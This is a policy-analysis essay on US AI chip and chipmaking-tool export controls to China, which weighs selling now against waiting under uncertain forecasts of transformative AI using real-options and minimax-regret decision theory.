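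One way to estimate the effect of refusing to sell is to compare products that the United States restricted with products it did not. A Bernstein Research analysis cited by CSIS found that a product's complexity predicted Chinese progress better than export controls did. But the United States restricted the hardest technologies, in which China would have made slow progress anyway. A fairer comparison would match products of similar difficulty. Another would match fabs of similar size, only some of which were subject to controls, and track what share of each fab's tool purchases were Chinese-made.

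Another way is to look for a jump in spending after each new rule, but this can miss what companies spend because they expect a rule. YMTC's campaign would appear as growth that came before the controls, even though fear of controls caused it. Dated records of purchases and investment plans would help, especially if they showed what managers feared when they made each decision.

Lifting a restriction would provide the most useful evidence. If Chinese companies cancelled orders for Huawei chips once they could buy Nvidia's, or if investors cut their plans for new fabs, the ban had been supporting the local industry. If the orders and plans stayed the same, the ban had made little difference, or its effect had become permanent. The H200 decision might have been such a test, but the Chinese government did not let its companies buy freely.

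### Beijing's limits on the H200

Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that each purchase needs separate approval from China's state planning agency. By early November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia's reported sales cover only a fraction of the stored chips, so most of them may still belong to Nvidia or its partners.

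The Chinese government worried that a flood of American processors could hold back the domestic chip industry and that the chips could be a security risk, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Companies had to say how many chips they needed and why, and the government might allow in fewer than 200,000 in total. It wanted the rest of the licensed chips kept outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). It also wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where they could. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, saw the limited imports as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

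Defenders of the controls can take this as proof that China would never have accepted lasting dependence. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that a self-sufficient China would pose "a greater risk of strategic surprise", but that it was unrealistic to keep the country dependent indefinitely. Critics can reply that Beijing became so wary because Washington had repeatedly cut off supplies. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

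On either reading, the delayed sale brought in much less than the American approvals suggested. If Beijing admits fewer than 200,000 of the roughly 880,000 chips approved, less than 23% of the sale goes through. In the licence example, a late sale would then gain less than 1.4 instead of 6, and waiting would be worth less than 1.2.

That loss may not be permanent. The Chinese government began to let in some H200s when the shortage of computing power became severe, and it could admit more. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia's products. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

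Some of the lasting damage has already happened, and a new sale would not repair it. CSIS concludes that no change in American policy could now persuade China to stop replacing foreign chipmaking tools. If that applies to AI chips too, the first bans were hard to undo, but refusing to sell one more batch adds little to the damage. The case for selling to keep China dependent was therefore strongest before 2018 and has weakened with each round of controls.

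### Research income and allies

A company that loses foreign sales has less to spend on its next product. ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support the research that leading technology companies need. Nvidia's recent results do not support this argument well, because licensed chips for China bring in only about 2% of its revenue. As long as other customers want every chip Nvidia can make, a ban on one country mostly changes who gets them. The loss would matter more if worldwide demand fell.

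Toolmakers depend more on China, but they may recover some of the lost sales elsewhere. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company bases its demand forecasts on how many wafers the world needs, regardless of where fabs make them. If China can't equip a fab, chipmakers may build that capacity in Taiwan or the United States with the same machines.

The controls have had a more durable effect on where American toolmakers operate. CSIS found that the three largest toolmakers' sales in China nearly equaled American exports of such tools to China in 2016, but were about three times those exports by 2024. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the equipment was shipping from other countries. Early controls covered only goods leaving the United States, and companies expanded in Singapore and Malaysia partly to avoid them. Repealing the controls would not by itself bring those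 factories back. Some Chinese customers also began requiring suppliers to remove American citizens from their supply chains.

Allied governments can lose patience too, as the Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act shows. Chatham House blames inconsistency more than strictness, because the reversals over the diffusion rule and the H200 left companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. It sees the growth of national AI projects as a sensible response to this unpredictability. Keeping a policy easy to change therefore has a drawback, because allies and customers protect themselves against the next change.

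### Did American satellite makers win their customers back?

Commercial satellites are a rare case in which the United States tightened a control, kept it for 15 years and then relaxed it. In the 1990s, American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches that had destroyed American-built satellites. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's list of military goods from March 1999. Even sales to allies then needed the same kind of licence as weapons.

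In the following years the American share of the world market fell and European manufacturers gained, though the size of the American decline depends on which satellites are counted. The company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite free of controlled American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. It dropped the product after American officials found that some of the parts were controlled.

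The controls were not the only cause. The telecommunications bust cut orders soon after 2000, the euro was weak when the rule began, and European governments had long supported their own manufacturers. As in the Chinese case, the effect of the controls is hard to isolate because Europe already wanted an independent satellite industry.

In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, while keeping the ban on exports to China. The reform removed an obstacle for American exporters, but it is hard to find a recovery that resulted from it. American companies build most of the world's commercial satellites today, but mainly because SpaceX has launched thousands for its own Starlink internet service, not because they won export sales back from Europe. Orders for the large communications satellites that had been at stake in 1999 fell in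 the years after the reform, and Airbus and Thales remained major suppliers of them.

Satellite operators can choose a new manufacturer each time they order, but AI developers are harder to win back because they write their software for a particular family of chips. For years this kept Chinese developers with Nvidia. If they rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, the difficulty of switching will keep them with Huawei instead. DeepSeek has now published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's chips.

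## How does uncertainty about when advanced AI arrives change the value of waiting?

In the licence example, the government estimates a 15% chance that transformative AI will arrive while the chips are still running. Selling now is better than waiting only if that chance is below about 9%, and current forecasts fall both above and below that threshold.

### What the forecasts measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They forecast when an AI system on commercial sale would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert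 saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, expects much earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, unless developers deliberately slow down. Different definitions do not explain the gap, because the group's milestone, an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, requires more ability than the panel's. However, it includes no condition about price or commercial sale.

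The two forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times. The panel answered in the spring, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November, mainly because of one new piece of evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

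That figure measures the pace of progress and doesn't give a date. It covers well-specified tasks at one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The same calculation with models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from AI's contribution to the research. If so, the pace could keep rising as the models improve.

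Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the point at which AI dramatically speeds up progress. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and the company says no current model seems close to being able to replace its researchers.

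Predicting when a milestone will arrive requires an estimate of how much progress remains, as well as the pace. If someone in 2026 thought the panel's milestone was 24 years away at the old pace, and the pace then doubled everywhere and stayed doubled, they would expect it in 12 years, in 2038. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes instead that the acceleration compounds. She estimates that to double overall progress, AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, because their work is also limited by computing power, which AI doesn't directly increase. If better models then speed up the researchers further, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. It could fail if experiments, chips or good ideas became scarce, but METR saw no such bottleneck, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in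 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### From a date to a hazard rate

To use the median forecast year for transformative AI in a licence decision, officials need to convert it into the chance that transformative AI will arrive while the chips are running. That chance depends on the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next moment given that it has not happened yet, usually quoted per year.

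If the panel's milestone stands in for transformative AI, its answers give a rough estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. An 80% chance that the milestone is reached this century, multiplied by a 25% chance that it is reached by 2039 if it is reached this century, gives a 20% chance by 2039. The same calculation gives 40% by 2050. These figures imply a hazard rate of about 1.7% a year until 2039 and 2.6% a year from 2039 to 2050. If chips sold now run for four years, the chance that transformative AI arrives while they are running is a little under 7%. In the licence example, selling now would be worth 6.7 and waiting 5.6, so the government should sell.

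On the AI Futures Project's forecast, the chance is at least 35%, so selling now would be worth −7.5 and waiting 3.9. Even if the government gives the panel's view nine times as much weight and uses the lowest figure in the AI Futures range, the combined chance is about 9.4%, and waiting is still slightly better.

The threshold formula for investment does not show how a wide spread of possible arrival dates for advanced AI should affect such a decision, because it models gradual drift rather than a single event.

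### An unwelcome event of unknown date

Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda, in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, study a firm that has to decide when to launch a product. Profits in the market are growing, but at some unknown date they will begin to shrink, perhaps because a rival will bring out something better. The firm pays a cost K to enter, which it cannot recover. Let r be the interest rate, g the rate at which profit grows before the turn and shrinks after it, and h the hazard rate of the turn. While the market is still growing, the firm should enter once yearly profit, x, reaches the level at which

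x = r × K + h × (K − x/(r + g))

The left side is the yearly profit the firm gives up by staying out. On the right, r × K is the interest it saves by paying the entry cost later. The term in brackets is the loss it would suffer if the market worsened just after it entered, and h is the yearly chance of that. As in Bernanke's bad news principle, only the unfavourable surprise affects the decision to wait.

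Suppose that entry costs $7,000 and that r and g are both 5%. If there is no risk of a turn, the firm should enter when profit reaches $350 a year. If the hazard rate is 10%, it should wait until profit reaches $525, and if the rate is 20%, $583. A higher hazard rate delays entry because the firm gains more from seeing whether the market survives a little longer.

Uncertainty about the date affects the decision only through the hazard rate, h. Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda prove that spreading the possible dates more widely around the same average makes the firm enter earlier if, and only if, it lowers the hazard rate at the firm's planned entry date. Otherwise it delays entry or makes no difference. They also find that more uncertainty can make the opportunity less valuable, which cannot happen in the standard theory. The firm enters when its expected profit is highest, but the market may still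 turn the next day, and a wider spread can make that more likely.

Unlike the product launch, chips remain a danger for years after they are sold. The chance that advanced AI arrives during the chips' working life is therefore a better measure than the hazard rate at the moment of sale, but the same ambiguity appears. The table below applies four invented forecasts to chips that last four years. In the first two forecasts, advanced AI arrives in 10 years on average, and in the last two, it arrives in 3 years on average. In each pair, the second forecast is more uncertain.

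| Forecast of arrival | Chance within four years | Sell now, harm of 50 | Sell now, harm of 13 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time from 8 to 12 years | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Either 2 or 18 years | 1/2 | −15 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Any time from 2 to 4 years | 1 | −40 | −3 | 0 |
| Either 1 or 5 years | 1/2 | −15 | 3.5 | 3 |

If advanced AI is expected in 10 years on average, the government that is fairly sure of the date can sell the chips now, because they will be scrap by year 8. With greater uncertainty, the chance that advanced AI arrives within the chips' life rises from 0 to one half. At the usual harm of 50, selling now would then be a serious mistake, and the government should wait.

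If advanced AI is expected in 3 years on average, the chance that it arrives before the chips wear out falls from 1 to one half when the date is more uncertain. That isn't enough to justify a sale when the harm is 50. When the harm is 13, a government that is sure of an early arrival should refuse to sell, but a less certain one should sell immediately, so greater uncertainty brings the irreversible step forward.

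When officials say that timelines are too uncertain to justify a sale, their argument is therefore sound only if their central estimate for transformative AI lies well beyond the life of the chips, as the panel's does. If they already expect transformative AI in 2028, doubt about that date is a reason to be less strict.

### What a quiet year teaches

The four forecasts also differ in how much a government learns if transformative AI does not arrive in the first few years. Under the "2 or 18" forecast, a government that reaches the third year without transformative AI knows it has fifteen years left and can safely sell several generations of chips. Under the "8 to 12" forecast, it learns nothing from those three years, because nobody expected transformative AI that early. Waiting can resolve uncertainty when the forecast covers a wide range of dates that includes early ones.

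Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda mostly assume that the hazard rate never rises over time, so if we survive one year, the next is no more dangerous. This assumption fits a forecast that concentrates the danger in the next few years, but not the panel's forecast, in which the hazard rate rises from about 1.7% to 2.6% around 2039.

A rising hazard rate can make the same sale more dangerous later than it is today. If transformative AI will arrive between 5 and 8 years from now, with every date equally likely, chips that last four years and are sold today will wear out before it arrives. The same chips sold in two years will be in use until year 6, so there is a one in three chance that it arrives during their lifetime. On the panel's figures, the chance is a little under 7% for four-year chips sold now, but about 10% for those sold in 2040 if transformative AI has still not arrived. The government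 in the licence example would sell in the first case and wait in the second.

This is an argument for selling older chips early, while the danger is still remote. The argument leaves out the trained models and the engineers' experience, which outlast the chips.

### Will the news come in time?

So far, the government in the licence example has always learned the truth before it has to decide on the late sale. If the news comes too late, it refuses that sale and gets 0, so waiting is worth 5.1 times the chance that the news comes in time. Waiting is therefore worth more than the 2.5 from selling now only if that chance is above about 49%.

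The requirement is stricter if the only possible news is a warning. Suppose the government waits a year and then sells unless it has seen signs of danger, and there are no false alarms. If no warning appears, there may be no danger, or the danger may not have produced a warning yet. Waiting then beats selling now only if a real danger has at least a 61% chance of producing a warning in time.

Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that waiting would reveal an acceleration in AI progress in time to act on it. In October 2026, Anthropic cautioned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. A week later, Zinner reports, the company added that this had already happened. Benchmarks measure a model only after the research behind it is finished, so they show a change of pace late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*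 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Outside observers learn even later. Anthropic published a report in August 2026 that put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, and most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. The public learned of this disagreement in November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

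Forecasters who follow the subject closely have also been surprised. In early April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made only a slight further change in August, when even under its most aggressive model there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group now reads METR's findings as implying a speedup of that size.

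These revisions show that a government can learn a lot by waiting a few months, but much of the news is about changes that have already happened. A government could get this news earlier by requiring AI companies to report internal measurements to officials in confidence. In the licence example, raising the chance of timely news from 50% to 80% is worth about 1.5 units to a government that waits. Without such reports, a government that puts that chance at 50% gains almost nothing by waiting.

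### Measures that take years to work

News that arrives before transformative AI can still come too late if the government's response takes years to have any effect. Economists have studied the same problem in industries where construction is slow.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company deciding when to build new capacity, and how much, without knowing future demand. When construction takes one year, greater uncertainty makes the company wait longer, which is the usual result. When construction takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect and can make the company build slightly earlier.

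Bar-Ilan and Strange found a similar reversal in 1996. As Gutiérrez and Ruiz-Aliseda explain their model, a firm that delays a slow project gives up profits several years away. The firm can abandon the project if conditions turn out badly, which limits its losses but not its gains. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the expected profit it loses by waiting, and this can outweigh the benefit of avoiding a mistake.

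Bans in compute policy can be slow to work. For a government that is still selling, waiting means continuing to sell until there is a warning. Suppose a ban on chipmaking tools takes four years to reduce the buyer's computing power, and the government will get one year's warning of transformative AI. If the AI is certain to arrive in 10 years, the government can sell tools until year 6 and the ban will still work in time. If it is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 15 years, the average is still 10, but the government must impose the ban by year 1 to be protected in the early case. The warning in that case would not come until year 4, so the government has to act without one.

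If the ban took only a year to work, the government could keep selling until the warning came. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response to work, so greater uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is a stronger reason to act early on slow measures than on fast ones.

Acting early has a drawback that the electricity model leaves out. A company's decision to build does not change demand for electricity, but a country that loses access to foreign chipmaking tools will try to make its own. If that takes the 10 to 15 years that ASML's chief executive expects, a ban imposed in year 1 might lose much of its effect by year 15.

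### Which controls suit which timelines?

In a 2025 debate about chip policy, one participant argued that controls would matter little whether advanced AI arrived soon or late. If AI advanced rapidly before about 2028, the chips that mattered would already be in place, and new factories would come too late. If AI developed gradually, the technology would spread everywhere, and the countries that used it best would gain most, wherever the chips were made. The participant also argued that some chips would get around the controls, so a ban would work like a tax, raising the price of chips without stopping them from going where they are most valuable.

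One reply was that short and long timelines are not the only possibilities. China is unlikely to catch up in chip manufacturing before 2035, so a shortage of computing power could limit the country for about a decade. Controls that leak can still have an effect. Even if two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many AI agents.

A semiconductor specialist replied that different controls take effect after different delays. A ban on finished chips begins to affect new models within a year or two, because a buyer needs 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips and a developer needs another 6 to 18 months to build a model with them. It affects the running of existing models sooner. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer. The 2019 ban on selling EUV lithography machines to China was clearly limiting SMIC by 2023. New controls on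 tools in 2025 might begin to affect chip output in the late 2020s and AI models around 2030. The delay for controls on memory would probably fall in between.

The original critic accepted much of this and agreed that export controls on chips probably mattered. But the critic pointed out that a control that starts working in 2030 is no use to someone who expects the decisive events by then.

Moving these estimates forward by a year gives a rough guide for measures taken at the end of 2026.

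| Measure | First effect on the buyer's AI | Arrival dates for which it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off rented compute | Almost at once | Any date while the ban lasts |
| Blocking finished chips | About 2028, sooner for running models | From 2028, while the ban lasts |
| Blocking memory | About 2029 or 2030 | From then until China makes enough of its own |
| Blocking chipmaking tools | About 2031 | From 2031 until China can replace them, perhaps around 2040 |

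If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, only the measures in the first row and revoking licences for chips still in a warehouse can make much difference before advanced AI arrives. Ending servicing of existing tools might also work faster than banning new ones. Chip controls would still affect the years afterwards, since a country needs computing power to run a very capable system as well as to train it.

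If advanced AI arrives in 2050, the panel's median estimate, no chip sold in 2026 will still be running. Controls on chipmaking tools may also no longer have an effect by then, unless they have slowed Chinese chip manufacturing by decades. The case for these controls is strongest if advanced AI arrives in the 2030s.

The choice between controls therefore depends on the full range of possible arrival dates and how likely each is. A government that was sure transformative AI would arrive in 2039 could sell chips freely for some years and concentrate on controlling chipmaking tools. A government that gave equal odds to 2028 and 2050 would have the same average date, but tool controls would take effect too late for 2028 and might no longer work by 2050. It would get more protection from restricting chips and rented compute, and from being able to cut off both quickly.

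### The case for looser controls

In February 2026, two months after President Trump announced the H200 decision, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision with an argument about timelines. A strict blockade might make sense if superintelligence were only a few years away and required the best American chips, because delaying China for a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not close, a blockade mainly shuts American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leaves that market to Chinese suppliers.

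Opponents of the sale had reasoned in a similar way, and disagreed with its supporters largely about how AI would progress. Brookings cites an article in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote that much depends on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". They thought the United States should tighten its controls if superintelligence was achievable.

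The licence example supports the conditional argument. If the chance of transformative AI within the life of the chips is 3%, selling now is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 5.8. But "not imminent" has to mean more than a few years away, because the chips will run for several years. The argument also applies much better to finished chips than to chipmaking tools, because a later arrival makes this year's chips less dangerous but gives this year's tools more time to produce new chips.

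Brookings also relied on the premise that progress had stalled. It said AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. It expected future progress to come from useful applications such as coding tools and described the leading models as increasingly hard to tell apart.

Later results contradicted this premise, including for the months just before the commentary appeared. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in early April that AI coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. METR measured the doubled pace from October 2025, so its estimate covers the whole winter when progress had supposedly levelled off.

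The same thing happened during the panel's own survey. One question was about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

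None of this proves that superintelligence is near. A person can accept that the pace of progress has doubled at one company and still think that AI is decades from doing every office job. But anyone defending looser controls on these grounds now has to argue for a long timeline despite rapid progress, which is harder than pointing to a plateau. The panel's dates offer some support for that argument, although they predate METR's findings by six months.

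Brookings also made an argument that does not depend on timelines. It doubted that the controls were working, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had built strong models despite them, and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had built one entirely on Chinese chips. Zhipu's model shows that Chinese chips can be used to build a strong model, but not that China has enough of them. China's chip output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

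A policy based on a forecast should change when the forecast changes. A government that loosened its controls because progress had stalled would have had reason to reconsider by May and strong reason by November. It could still have stopped most of the H200 sale, because deliveries had been slow.

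## How should a government choose when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

In the licence example, the government should sell now if it trusts the expert panel's forecast, which implies about a 7% chance that transformative AI comes soon, and wait if it trusts the AI Futures Project's, which implies at least 35%. The product-launch model similarly requires a hazard rate, and McDonald and Siegel's threshold requires a volatility. When officials can't agree on these numbers, the methods give them different answers and no way to choose between them.

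If the forecasts are averaged, people will still disagree about how much weight to give each one. The government should wait if the panel's view gets 90% of the weight, and sell if it gets 95%.

One view is that the government should pick probabilities anyway. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces this view to the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable rules acts as if they had a probability for every outcome. This result helps one official to be consistent, but it does not settle what to do when officials disagree about the probabilities. A public body also has to defend its decision to the companies that lose by it, which is hard to do if the decision rests on a probability that one official made up.

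Part of the choice needs no probability. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists agree nobody should choose an option that another option matches in every case and beats in at least one. In the licence example, if transformative AI comes soon, waiting and selling only if the chips prove harmless is worth as much as never selling. If it does not come soon, waiting is worth 6 more. The government can therefore rule out permanent refusal, as long as it trusts that it will learn in time whether the chips are harmless. To choose between selling now and waiting, officials only need to agree on whether the chance that transformative AI comes soon is above or below 9%, so an official who says 15% and one who says 60% would make the same choice.

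### Judging by the worst probability

Economists use "ambiguity" to mean that a decision-maker has a range of probabilities and no view on which is most plausible, and "risk" to mean uncertainty with known odds. In the usual model, a cautious decision-maker values each option using the probability in the range that is least favourable to that option.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) found that ambiguity and risk affect the value of an investment opportunity in opposite ways. Its simplest example has the same structure as Pindyck's widget factory. The table starts from his figures and adds risk or ambiguity.

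| Next year's price | Build now | Wait a year | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 or $50, equal odds | $300 | $386 | $86 |
| More risk: $175 or $25, equal odds | $300 | $511 | $211 |
| More ambiguity: $150 or $50, chance of a rise between 40% and 60% | $200 | $309 | $109 |

More risk makes the opportunity more valuable, because a firm that waits can collect the higher price and avoid the lower one. More ambiguity makes it less valuable, because the firm now assumes only a 40% chance of a rise. Both make waiting more attractive relative to building now. Ambiguity reduces the value of building now by $100 but the value of waiting by only $77, because a firm that waits gets nothing if the price falls and so has less to lose when a fall is more likely.

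The same happens with a chip licence. If the chance of transformative AI coming soon is 5%, selling now is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth 5.7. If the government knows only that the chance is between 0 and 10%, both options are worth least at 10%, where selling is worth 5 and waiting is worth 5.4. A government that goes by the worst case should therefore wait, even though the middle of the range is still 5%.

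### Does acting end the exposure?

Ambiguity about probabilities can also hasten an irreversible step. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) describes an investor who can pay 145 for a project whose value has risen from 100 to 150. Investing now would gain 5. The investor can also wait one period, when the value will rise or fall by half. A rise to 225 would allow a gain of 80, but the investor values a gain next period at a fifth of the same gain today. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, waiting is worth 8, so the investor waits. If the chance of a rise could be either a half or a quarter, a cautious investor assumes a quarter. Waiting is then worth only 4, so the investor invests now.

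Miao and Wang explain the difference by whether the decision-maker still faces uncertainty after acting. Their investor receives a known sum and no longer depends on the odds, so ambiguity makes only waiting less attractive. The owner of a new factory depends on uncertain prices for years, so ambiguity also makes investing less attractive and may delay it.

A chip sale looks like the first of these to the seller, who is paid on delivery, but for the government it is much closer to the factory. The gain of 10 is fairly certain, but the sale exposes the government to a possible harm of 50 for as long as the chips run. Even with a single payoff, Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, finds that a long enough lag between the decision and the payoff can change the conclusion from "act sooner" to "wait", because the decision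 no longer settles the uncertainty.

Ambiguity also favours restriction when the restriction is the irreversible step. *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity* (Asano, 2008) models a government that can end its emissions by paying a cost it cannot recover. Greater ambiguity about future costs and benefits makes the government act sooner, whereas in Pindyck's work greater risk makes it act later. Ambiguity about the danger from chips is therefore a reason both to delay a sale and to bring forward a ban.

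Ambiguity about the market, by contrast, favours selling early. *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort, 2013) models an opportunity that grows more valuable with time but may vanish at an unknown rate. A cautious investor takes it sooner when that rate is more ambiguous. A government that fears losing its buyer is in a similar position. Suppose the chance that a late sale falls through is between 20% and 60%, and everyone agrees that the probability of the danger is 15%. If the government assumes 60%, waiting is worth about 2.0 and selling now is worth 2.5, so it should sell now. But if the probability of the danger could be above 16%, waiting is again the better choice, because a slightly higher chance of losing 50 matters more than a much higher chance of missing a gain of 6.

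People do not reliably behave as these models predict. When Della Seta and colleagues tested their model in a laboratory experiment, participants waited longer under ambiguity, contrary to its prediction. Izhakian and Yermack's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* found the predicted pattern among company executives, who held their options longer when share prices were volatile and exercised them earlier when ambiguity was high. These results don't show what a government ought to do, but they are a reason not to assume that officials already have a consistent attitude to ambiguity.

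The main weakness of judging by the worst is that one end of the range of forecasts decides the choice. If forecasts run from 7% to 35%, only the 35% counts. Even if the expert panel lowered its figure to 1%, the government would still wait. If every forecast were below 9%, the government would sell, but a single new forecast of 35% would make it wait.

At the extreme, the government rules out no probability and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. It would then refuse a sale that gained 1,000 if harmless and lost 1 otherwise. Savage called this kind of rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence could change its advice, according to lecture slides from the London research centre cemmap. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves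 that, in a large class of policy problems where data can never fully settle the question, a decision-maker using maximin does best to ignore all the data. Maximin is therefore a poor rule for a government that hopes to learn by waiting.

### The smallest regret

Savage's alternative, which needs no probabilities, compares each outcome with the best the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. The shortfall is the "regret", and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

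| Choice | Regret if transformative AI comes soon | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 0 − (−40) = 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait, and sell only if harmless | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
| Never sell | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the government should wait. The rule also supports making the sale that gains 1,000 or loses 1, since the regret from selling is at most 1. Anderson and Zachary give another reason planners like the rule. If one scenario is a disaster whatever anyone does, maximin picks the option that is slightly less bad in that disaster, regardless of how the options compare in other scenarios. Minimax regret gives weight to scenarios in which the choice makes a difference.

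Climate economists have used the rule for the same reason it appeals here. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied it to uncertainty about both which climate model is right and how to discount the future, and favoured a low discount rate of 2%. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests candidate policies against a range of model structures and favours faster emissions cuts.

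Suppose instead that a delayed chip sale gains only 2. At a probability of 15%, selling now has the higher expected value, at 2.5 against 1.7 for waiting. The largest regret from waiting rises to 8, but that is far below the 40 from selling now, so under the regret rule waiting is still the better choice.

This is prudent if 15% is a rough guess. Waiting yields only 0.8 less on average at that figure, and becomes the better choice once the chance passes 17%. But the rule ignores probabilities even when people have them, so a government following it would still wait if everyone agreed that the chance was one in a thousand. Selling would then be worth 9.95 and waiting 2.0, and giving up almost 8 units to avoid such an unlikely danger would clearly be a mistake.

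Anderson and Zachary describe a way to restore part of that knowledge by limiting the probabilities to a range and comparing each option's largest expected regret within it. With a range of 7% to 35%, selling now has an expected regret of up to 0.35 × 40 = 14, and waiting up to 0.93 × 8 = 7.4, so the government should wait. If officials could agree that the chance was no higher than 18%, the largest expected regret from selling would fall to 7.2, and they should sell. This seems the most sensible version for chip licences because it uses both ends of the range. It also lets officials argue about the highest probability anyone can reasonably defend instead of the exact one.

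The regret rule has another fault, which a chip company could exploit. In the earlier example where a late sale gains 6, suppose the company also proposes a far bigger deal, which would gain 50 if harmless and lose 100 otherwise. The big deal has a largest regret of 100, so a government following the rule would not choose it. But it raises the best possible result in the harmless case from 10 to 50, which raises the largest regret from waiting to 44. The largest regret from the original sale is still 40, so the rule switches from waiting to selling now. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners choosing among rival companies' projects are open to this kind of manipulation.

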